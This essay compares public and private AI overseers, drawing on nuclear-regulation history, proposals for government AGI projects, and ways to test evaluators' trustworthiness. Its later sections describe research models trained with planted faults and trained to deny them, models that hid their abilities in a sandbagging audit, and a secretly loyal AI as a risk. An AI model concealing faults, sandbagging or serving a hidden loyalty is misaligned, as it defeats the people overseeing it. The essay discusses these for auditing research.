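In the late 1960s, companies began ordering much larger reactors. Experts realised that if the core of one melted, the building around it might not contain the radioactivity. Public safety now depended heavily on emergency cooling systems, which engineers had hardly tested. But Walker writes that the Commission diverted money from safety research on existing types of reactor to the development of breeder reactors, despite complaints from its expert panel and its own regulatory staff. The regulatory staff was also overstretched, growing by about 50% between 1965 and 1970 while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%.

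In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model of a nuclear reactor. They heated a simulated core, let the cooling water escape through a break and injected the emergency supply. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. The results cast doubt on the calculations that engineers used to predict what would happen in an accident. They didn't show that real systems would fail, because the model's core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor.

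The Commission tried to keep the results from the public and even withheld information from the congressional committee. Electricity companies were demanding faster licences, and the chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder programme. But the Commission also set up a task force, asked for more money for safety research, and in June 1971 issued interim rules that would force some plants to reduce their power.

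When news of the tests came out, outside critics and some scientists at the Commission's laboratories questioned whether the interim rules were adequate. Public hearings began in January 1972, and the Commission announced new cooling requirements in December 1973. The secrecy had therefore delayed criticism that the Commission later had to answer.

Walker judges that the Commission considered development more immediate than safety, but not more important. Its officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that someone would build the reactors. If he is right, an agency responsible for both developing and overseeing AI could make the same mistake even if all its staff were honest.

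The Atomic Energy Commission had given its regulators a separate director in 1961 and moved them to another building in 1963, but they still reported to the commissioners who promoted nuclear power. Congress split the agency in 1974. Its two successors began work in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, took over development. The split ended the conflict of roles at the top but did not guarantee safety, and the accident at Three Mile Island happened four years later.

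### Whether government can regulate itself

Separating the regulator from the builder may not be enough if both belong to the government. *Can the Government Regulate Itself?* (Wilson and Rachal, 1977) argues that even efficient and responsive agencies may fail when one has to change another's behaviour, and that regulation works better when someone outside government runs the regulated operation.

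One likely reason is that public bodies are harder to punish than firms, as Konisky and Teodoro later argued. Another is that the president may settle a disagreement between two agencies as if it were a dispute between colleagues. This was already a problem in the 1970s, when the Environmental Protection Agency was trying to apply pollution rules to the power stations of the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority. *EPA, TVA, and pollution control* examines that effort.

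American nuclear law gives overseers more power over private reactors than over the government's own weapons plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down private reactors. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons plants, and the department must give the board access and respond to its recommendations but doesn't have to accept them (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*).

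Military secrecy may partly explain this weaker oversight. The government can also choose to subject its own plants to binding rules. The Tennessee Valley Authority's reactors, for example, need licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, just as private ones do. Wilson and Rachal's argument is therefore better understood as a warning about a tendency than as a claim that government can never regulate itself.

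If the argument is right that government regulates best when it isn't the operator, people who trust public overseers have a reason to want AI development to stay in private hands.

### The case for a government project

Some people want the US government to take charge of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that a government project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He thought the government might not employ the researchers itself. AI companies might instead merge more or less voluntarily and work for it as defence contractors, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

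Aschenbrenner gives three main reasons for such a project:

- **Command.** He expects superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, to be the most powerful military weapon. He thinks no chief executive or non-profit board should control it, and that courts, laws and military norms have restrained government power for far longer than any AI company's special structure has lasted.
- **Security.** He doubts that a private company could stop China from stealing its models without extensive help from American intelligence agencies.
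- **Safety.** Companies have commercial incentives to race. A single project could use some of its lead over rivals to work on safety, whereas separate companies would first have to agree to slow down together.

He also doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up if AI began to improve very quickly. Leaders might have to decide within days whether to delay training because of an ambiguous warning, while hearing that China had stolen their model. He compares this to fighting a war. He isn't confident that a government project would be competent, but he argues that the alternative is worse.

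The comparison with war also weakens his argument about safety. If officials believe that a few months' delay could lose a war, they may be no more willing than a company to act on an ambiguous warning. The Atomic Energy Commission was competing only to build power stations, yet it granted its 1956 permit because it didn't want to delay an important programme.

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accept a large national programme but want it to resemble the Apollo moon programme, which was public and run by civilians. They argue that a secret military project would concentrate power, make the public suspicious of AI and encourage a militarised race with China. Openness would help outsiders notice mistakes, but it doesn't remove the conflict of roles. NASA both ran Apollo and decided whether its spacecraft were safe to use, including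 the one in which three astronauts died in a fire during a launch pad test in 1967.

### One project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought examines whether Western countries should merge their AGI efforts and considers three effects of doing so.

The project would probably reduce racing between Western developers, though teams inside it might still compete. Its effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling computing power could increase America's lead and give it more time to pause later. But China might merge its own efforts in response, bureaucracy might slow the project, and politicians who had justified it as a way to beat China might find it harder to stop.

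The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would be a more valuable target. Governments could also help several companies protect their models, or require them to do so.

Forethought worries most that a single project would concentrate power. The project would be closer to the government, and fewer outsiders would have both the technical skill and the incentive to expose malpractice. Someone inside might build an AI secretly loyal to one person or group. A government could write checks and balances into the project's rules but abandon them later. Competition is harder to abandon because companies have to respond to one another to survive.

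Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that a merger would probably do more harm than good. This depends partly on its view that the chance of catastrophe from AI that people can't control is below 10%. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher, and that a merger would reduce it, could accept more concentration of power in return.

Forethought also thinks that the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. This is close to the design claim, although Forethought asks how many projects there should be, not who should own them.

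### Investors as owners and government as regulator

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI, with shares that people and governments around the world can buy. The government of the country where a company is based would set the safety rules. It could block a dangerous product or stop the company from developing more advanced models until the company met certain standards. In return, the government would promise not to seize the company.

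He argues that this would create a "dual veto", because the company and the government would each have significant power. A nationalised project would put both kinds of power in one place. He adds that a purely American government project would exclude the 95.8% of the world's people who live elsewhere. Under his model they could at least buy shares, though he accepts that poor people would have very little influence.

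Bostrom's plan could bring the conflict of roles back in another form. In the version with a single company, the government might subsidise that company, obstruct its competitors and buy its stock. It would then be promoting the company it was supposed to regulate, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with the nuclear industry. Bostrom also wants political and business leaders to own shares so that they will oppose nationalisation. But they would then also have a reason to oppose a safety order that halved the share price. Barring anyone with power over the company's safety from owning its shares would reduce this problem, but would also weaken the protection against nationalisation.

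He shares Aschenbrenner's concern that regulation may be too slow and suggests that officials might need to work inside the company. They would learn about dangers sooner, but might also come to share the company's goals. The independence conditions for private evaluators would therefore matter for these officials too.

### Safeguards inside a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralised US project safer, without taking a position on whether the US should have one. Her most important proposal is a civilian board of technical experts, which Congress would authorise to forbid the project from training a large new model or using it internally. Before each major stage, the technical teams would have to present evidence that it was safe to continue, and approval would require a supermajority of the board.

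She also proposes letting any member of the technical staff pause training immediately, with approval from increasingly senior people needed to extend the pause. A special inspector general could investigate whether the project followed its own safety rules. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe but not help decide how much risk to accept, so that the wish to continue would be less likely to influence its estimates.

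Unlike the board, the Atomic Energy Commission's expert panel could only advise in 1956, so its doubts could not stop the permit. The supermajority requirement might matter less, since the commissioners' three-to-one vote would have met a two-thirds threshold. It matters more that the board's members would not be responsible for finishing the project. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to judge only technical safety, as far as possible, and leave decisions about foreign rivals to others.

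The president might still appoint members who shared his desire to win. She suggests Senate confirmation and a limit on how many members may come from one party, as at the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. These rules would make it harder to fill the board with loyalists, but they would not help if both parties wanted to beat China at almost any cost.

### Who could stop each project

The proposals leave different people outside the project, with different powers over it.

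| Proposal | Who would be outside | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's government project | Congress, courts and allied governments | Congress could withhold money, the Senate could reject the project's leaders, and courts could hear any cases that reached them |
| Chessen and Martell's open programme | Congress, researchers and the public | Congress could withhold money, and others could criticise what they saw |
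| Forethought's well-governed version of several projects | Rival developers and a central approval body | Rivals could expose bad practice, and the central body could refuse permission to train a much more capable model |
| Bostrom's investor-owned companies | The home government, foreign governments and shareholders | The home government could halt development, foreign governments could restrict products in their own countries, and shareholders could vote |
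| Hastings-Woodhouse's centralised project | Congress, with a board and an inspector general set apart from the technical teams | The board could stop training, and the inspector general could investigate and report to Congress |

Congress can't use its powers over a project it doesn't know about. Bostrom notes that only a handful of its leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and that Harry Truman, the vice president, learned of it only after President Roosevelt's death. To avoid repeating this, Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm key officials in a government AI project. But confirmation happens before an official has made any decisions, and he concedes that hardly anyone has worked out how the project's checks and balances would operate.

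Rival developers have the skill to recognise bad practice and a commercial reason to expose it. But they can't see most of what happens inside one another's laboratories, and may keep quiet about a fault they share. The central approval body in Forethought's example would be more useful against a danger common to all developers, provided it didn't run its own project.

### Whether removing profit removes the danger

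Supporters of a government project can fairly argue that it would remove one source of danger, since it wouldn't have to release a model early to satisfy investors or win customers. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that it could set a single standard for when to pause, without worrying that a less careful American company would take the lead. But if companies did the work as defence contractors, they might still earn more by meeting deadlines.

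Rivalry between states would remain and might get worse. In the race model, a merger that doubled America's lead would not improve safety if it also doubled the enmity between the rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that when tests are inconclusive, the project might accept some risk of catastrophe to avoid being overtaken.

A government project could also face fewer of the outside checks that now restrain AI companies. The state attorneys general who obtained changes to OpenAI's restructuring would have much less power over a federal project. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had come from a secret government project, officials might have asked the company to keep quiet and might never have let METR investigate.

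A government could avoid much of this loss by giving an outside regulator the legal power to inspect and stop its project. But the regulator could then delay a project the government badly wanted. The Atomic Energy Commission opposed much milder reforms in 1957, when Congress asked it only to publish its experts' reports and hold public hearings.

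## How the claims could be tested on AI overseers

The history of nuclear power suggests how AI overseers might behave, but it can't settle the argument about them. To test the ownership and design claims on AI, their supporters would have to say in advance what they expect to see.

Researchers should at the same time test a third claim, that the particular people in charge matter most. In an online discussion of his proposal for investor-owned AGI companies, Bostrom wrote that government officials, university heads and charity executives sometimes misuse their positions too, and that critics need a reason to think companies are worse. A reader suggested comparing measures of corruption in the public and private sectors. Bostrom doubted that academic research would reveal much. He thought the answer might depend mainly on how much one trusts the specific people likely to lead AI companies,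 compared with those who would run or control a government project.

The claim that an overseer's trustworthiness depends on the people who run it is easy to defend in hindsight, because anyone can explain an honest report by saying that the director was honest. The claim can be tested only if its supporters name the directors they trust before those directors take over.

### What each claim predicts

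The table assumes the usual version of the ownership claim, on which public bodies protect safety better.

| Observation | Ownership claim | Design claim | People claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overseer publishes a result that embarrasses whoever pays for it | Public bodies do this more often, even when their funders have the same power over them | Bodies do this when the funder can't cut their money or stop the report, whoever owns them | The same body does this under one director and not under another |
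| A new government takes office | A public overseer behaves much as before, because it is still public | Its conduct changes if the government alters its budget, powers or rules on publication | Its conduct changes when its leaders or the ministers above them change, even if the rules don't |
| A private company lists its shares on a stock market | The company behaves much as before, because it is still private | Its conduct changes if the listing alters who can dismiss the directors or how staff are paid | It behaves much as before while the same people run it |
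| Evaluators look for faults in the same models | Public bodies find more, even with equal tools, time and access | Bodies with better tools, more time and pay for accuracy find more | Success depends on the individual testers, and follows them to their next employer |

Recent changes of government already provide some evidence. The governing party changed in Britain in 2024 and in the United States in 2025. The American testing unit later stopped most of its public reports, while UK AISI kept publishing. Both are public bodies, so ownership can't explain the difference. Their formal design doesn't explain it well either, since neither has its own statute and British ministers could probably have stopped the reports too. The contrast gives some support to the claim about people, but it is only one pair of cases, and the two bodies also differ in budget and in their relations with security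 agencies.

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 offers another test. The founders still control a majority of the votes, so a supporter of the design claim might expect little change. But employees can now see the value of their shares every day, which could make them less patient with a delay. Supporters of each claim could record in advance how long they expect Anthropic to pause after its next serious safety failure. A shorter pause might still reflect closer competition from rivals rather than the listing.

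The people claim and the design claim can both be partly true. The choice of director matters more when the rules let the director decide what to publish. If so, conduct should vary less between directors at bodies with a legal duty to publish.

### Models with planted faults

In a planted-fault test, researchers train a model to misbehave in a specific way and see whether an evaluator notices. To compare public and private evaluators, they would give both the same kinds of faulty models, mixed with normal ones, and the same time, tools and access. Without the normal models, an evaluator could get a perfect score by calling every model faulty.

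*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for tests of this kind. Each has one of 14 planted faults, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions or a habit of inventing sources about AI safety. The researchers also trained the models not to admit their faults when asked. An AI agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its fault. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

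With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. When Sheshadri and colleagues added other tools one at a time, its success rate ranged from 22.3% to 58.0%. Some tools lowered the rate by sending the agent after false leads. Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest.

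The agent's results varied by more than 35 percentage points with no change of owner or motive. If a study let public and private bodies use their own tools, its results could easily reflect differences in those tools rather than in trustworthiness. AuditBench did not compare institutions. Most of its researchers came from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, so someone else would need to design a test that compares public and private bodies. The test would also need new models, because evaluators could have studied the published ones.

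*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test of people. A team looking for models that hid their abilities at first classified only one of five correctly. The researchers came from UK AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit FAR.AI. Because public and private bodies worked together, the results don't show which is better.

A comparison would need many more models than that. Suppose one body finds 60% of planted faults and another finds 80%. Researchers usually want a test that would wrongly report a difference between equally good bodies only 5% of the time, and would detect a real gap of this size 80% of the time. The number of faults that each body has to examine is then:

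n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2)]² ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)²

Here 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and 80% standards, and 0.7 is the average of the two detection rates. The answer is 81.1, so each body needs about 82 faults. If the true rates were 70% and 80%, each would need about 294.

If one body finds 60% of faults and the other finds 80%, a study with 14 faults for each body would have roughly a 20% chance of detecting the difference. With 56 faults each, the chance would be about 64%, but only if the faults were unrelated. AuditBench's 56 models cover 14 faults in four versions each, and an evaluator who recognises one version will probably recognise the others. Giving both bodies the same faults could reduce the number needed. About 37 shared faults might be enough if the better body found everything that the other found.

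Even 82 faults would take one evaluator more than a year and a half if each took a week, not counting the normal models. Evaluators also can't repeat the test once they know the answers, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out about human teams. AI agents can repeat it easily, but then the study measures the agents more than the institution that uses them.

People work harder when they know they are being tested, so an announced test would measure an evaluator's competence but reveal little about its motives. To learn about motives, a developer would have to send the evaluator a faulty model as if it were awaiting release, at a time when the evaluator had a reason to please the developer. The evaluator would have to agree in general to surprise tests, much as shops agree to visits from mystery shoppers. The planted fault should be harmless in case the model escapes.

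### Several bodies testing one model

Another approach is to have several private and public bodies evaluate the same model and submit their results before seeing each other's. If the private bodies consistently reported fewer problems than the public ones, that would suggest they were more lenient, provided that nothing else explained the gap.

Public institutes have found that differences in how they run a test can change a model's score. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that their scores on school mathematics problems differed by more than five percentage points. When the institutes compared their code, they found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and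 extracted its answers differently. After a correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%.

On a test of reading comprehension, the model scored 82.7 when the American institute tested it and 73.3 when the British one did. The American institute had spent more time writing instructions that helped the model do well. None of the three institutes had an obvious reason to favour the model, so a similar gap between a public and a private evaluator would be weak evidence of bias. The experts met every week during the exercise, so their results weren't independent.

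A later exercise involved nine participants, including UK AISI, Singapore's institute and the European Commission. Its main purpose was to improve methods for testing AI agents, not to compare results, according to *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The participants divided the work. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, for example, Singapore ran the main tests and the others helped translate the tasks and judge the answers. That is a sensible way to build shared methods, but it can't show which institute is stricter.

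In June and July 2025, two private companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, tried something closer to a parallel evaluation by testing each other's public models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, report that two of OpenAI's models behaved as well as Anthropic's or better overall. Anthropic therefore published a result favorable to a competitor. This is only weak evidence against the idea that companies always slant their findings in their own favor, because the companies exchanged results before publication and each could have retaliated against an unfair report. Anthropic had more access to its own models than to OpenAI's, so Bowman and colleagues did not attempt precise comparisons.

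Different scoring methods can produce disagreements that look like bias. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several automatic ways of scoring the same 2,160 attempts by AI agents at tasks such as airline and retail customer service. The benchmark's own scoring rules and an AI judge gave the same verdict only 56.2% of the time. When the AI judge scored an attempt twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. If one body used the rules and another used the judge, they would consistently disagree in the same direction, and each might suspect the other of dishonesty.

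Researchers could test whether the bodies' results differ because of their methods or their motives by asking each body to test the same model twice, once with its own method and once with a method they all share. If a difference disappears under the shared method, the choice of method caused it. That choice could still be self-serving, since a lenient evaluator may prefer a lenient method. The bodies should therefore choose their methods before they learn whose model they will test.

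### A register of evaluations begun

An overseer can mislead the public by publishing only some of its reports, even if every report is accurate. Suppose a body completes 20 evaluations, half of which find serious problems. If it publishes nine of the ten reassuring reports and three of the ten worrying ones, readers will see serious problems in a quarter of the published reports instead of half.

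Leading medical journals publish a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling patients, so others can notice if the results never appear. An AI evaluator could likewise register which model it will test, for which dangers, and when it expects to report. An auditor could then directly test the first row of the table by comparing how often each body publishes results that embarrass its funder with how often it publishes results that don't.

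*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes pre-registration as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". The study, which examined how the software around a model affects its measured safety, did pre-register its own plans. It listed 29 choices researchers could make in the analysis and found that the scoring method alone could create or reverse a safety effect. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that researchers can keep changing the model, instructions or settings until they get the result they want, sometimes without realising it.

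Some proposals aim to make registration normal. *Reproducibility* (2025) recommends that publishers of AI research require it, while acknowledging that registration can make projects longer and more stressful. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) refers to a forthcoming protocol for AI evaluations called PREP-eval. The American, British and Singaporean institutes also discussed registering experiments and agreeing on how to report negative results.

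Secrecy makes a register harder to run. UK AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Developers also won't want competitors to learn about an unreleased model. The register could keep an entry sealed until the model's release, then show that an evaluation took place even if the findings remained secret. If the US testing unit had used such a register, outsiders would know how many reports the June 2026 halt stopped.

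An evaluator could still write a vague entry, or run a quick private test and register the full evaluation only if it liked the result. The best evaluators also follow up surprises, which they can't describe in advance, so the rules should let them depart from the plan as long as they say so. A register can show that a report is missing but not why, so somebody with access to the secret results would have to check whether the evaluator withheld the report to protect the public or its funder.

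### Before and after an audit law

When a law takes effect on a known date, researchers can compare what developers did before and after. The start of the EU's enforcement powers in August 2026 is one such date. But other things change at the same time, so they also need to compare these developers with ones the law doesn't cover.

Suppose a law requires outside audits of large developers only. Before the law, both large and small developers fix 40% of reported weaknesses within a month. Afterwards, large developers fix 70% and small ones fix 60%. Large developers improved by 30 points, but small ones improved by 20 without being covered by the law, so the law's estimated effect on large developers is 10 points. Hausman used the same kind of comparison to study nuclear reactors.

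This estimate is reliable only if large and small developers would otherwise have improved equally, which is doubtful. Large developers face more scrutiny and would probably prepare for the law before it took effect. Foreign customers don't provide a reliable comparison either, since a developer that makes a model safer for one market may sell the same model everywhere. Researchers would also need a measure other than the number of known faults, because good audits increase that number.

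Such a law changes the rules but not who owns the auditors, so a good result would support the design claim without showing whether public or private auditors do better. A government could test the ownership claim by randomly assigning each developer to a public or private auditor, with equal fees, access and publication duties. The clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposed could do this if its pool of auditors included a government institute.

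Someone who favours public overseers might object that putting public and private overseers on equal terms removes the powers and rights that usually come with public ownership. A government could test public oversight with those powers and rights included by assigning some developers to the usual public arrangements and others to the usual private ones.

### Records of people who change jobs

Staff who move between developers and overseers can help test the claim that an overseer's people matter more than its ownership or design. If a tester finds as many faults at a government institute as she did at a company, her skill and character probably matter more than her employer. If her results change when she moves, the employer's ownership or design may be the cause. Records of moves could also show whether officials were gentler with a company in the year before they joined it.

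Some of these records already exist. Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) identified 98 senior officials from the Biden administration who had gone to work in the AI industry by early August. A later newsletter from the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against such moves, counted more than 100, including 22 at OpenAI. Because the group searched only for people who had joined AI companies, its data can't show whether they had behaved differently in office from officials who stayed in government or went elsewhere. Most of the officials it found had also not worked as AI overseers.

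OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano as a director in September, according to Financial News (2026). He had previously led AI safety work at the US testing unit, and was still a senior technical adviser at the Commerce Department. A researcher could examine whether the unit treated OpenAI more gently while he worked there, but the unit publishes so little that outsiders would have almost nothing to compare.

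British records give more detail about dates and restrictions. McDonald (2026), a science minister, told Parliament how the government handled Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic while Clifford chaired ARIA, a public research funding agency. Officials learned of his plans on 31 July, a month before the public did. They barred him from decisions that might benefit Anthropic, and he announced his resignation as chair in September. City AM's *Why Westminster's finest keep ending up on Big Tech's payroll* reports that a government committee imposed two-year lobbying bans on former prime minister Rishi Sunak, who now advises Anthropic and Microsoft, and on his former chief of staff. *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (2025) uses records of this kind from Japan.

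An official's move to a company doesn't prove that she did it a favour. An official who hopes for a job might go easy on a company, or might be especially tough to show her skill. People who choose public work also differ from those who don't. The Star reports that many of UK AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies, while the institute pays most of them no more than £145,000 a year. If they turned out to be unusually honest, a supporter of the people claim would credit their character, but a supporter of the design claim could answer that the low pay attracted honest people.

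### How much one pause can show

When researchers can't run an experiment, they have to learn what they can from single events, such as OpenAI's pauses in 2026. Bayes' rule shows how far an event should change someone's belief. Suppose there are two possibilities. Either a company's leaders have a conscience, meaning that they would give up money to protect outsiders, or they care only about protecting the company. Then:

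P(conscience | pause) = P(pause | conscience) × P(conscience) ÷ P(pause)

Imagine someone who thinks the two possibilities equally likely. After a public security breach, she expects leaders with a conscience to pause 90% of the time and self-protective leaders to pause 80% of the time, because they fear lawsuits and regulation. The company pauses. Her new belief that its leaders have a conscience is:

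(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.45 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 53%

The pause raised her estimate from 50% to 53%, and it would raise a more sceptical person's from 20% to 22%. Both changes should be small because a body protecting itself would be almost as likely to pause as one acting on conscience.

If the company had not paused, her belief that its leaders have a conscience would have changed much more, falling from 50% to 33%. This is because, in this example, leaders with a conscience fail to pause 10% of the time and self-protective ones 20%. A company can therefore lose more trust by carrying on after a breach than it can gain by stopping.

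Proof that a leader gave up profit for safety when nobody could reward the decision would be far more informative. Suppose 30% of leaders with a conscience would secretly reject a profitable but dangerous model design, compared with 3% of self-protective leaders. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that a leader had a conscience should raise it to about 91% after finding proof of such a decision, even though most leaders with a conscience would not have made it.

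The same reasoning applies to public bodies. Both an honest institute and one that wanted to please an American president would publish a critical report on a Chinese model, so such a report is weak evidence of independence. A critical report on an American company that the president favoured would be much stronger evidence. These percentages are guesses, and people who disagree about them will draw different conclusions from the same event. Writing them down beforehand at least prevents someone from deciding, after each pause, that it confirms what they already believed.

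### What none of these tests can settle

A planted-fault test with 82 faults per body can show that one body is better than another, but not that public bodies are better than private ones. That comparison needs enough bodies of each kind, and only a handful of organisations can test frontier models well. If a study ranked three public and three private bodies and ownership made no difference, one group would still take all top three places 10% of the time (in two of the 20 possible combinations). Even the most one-sided result would therefore fail the usual 5% significance standard. With four of each, a completely one-sided result would pass, but it could fail if just one public and one private body swapped places.

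Developers also choose which evaluators to admit. If careful developers invite strict evaluators and careless ones invite lenient evaluators or none, the strict evaluators will see safer models and may report fewer problems. Assigning evaluators by lottery would solve this among the developers that take part, but the ones that refuse may be the most dangerous. Open models avoid this problem because anyone can test them, but overseers most need to examine models that have not yet been released.

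Disasters are too rare to make up for these gaps. If an overseer cleared 300 models and none caused a catastrophe, each model could still have had a 1% chance of causing one, because 300 models with that risk would all turn out safe about 5% of the time. Collecting such a record would take many years. By then the models would be very different, and the overseer might have new directors, powers and owners.
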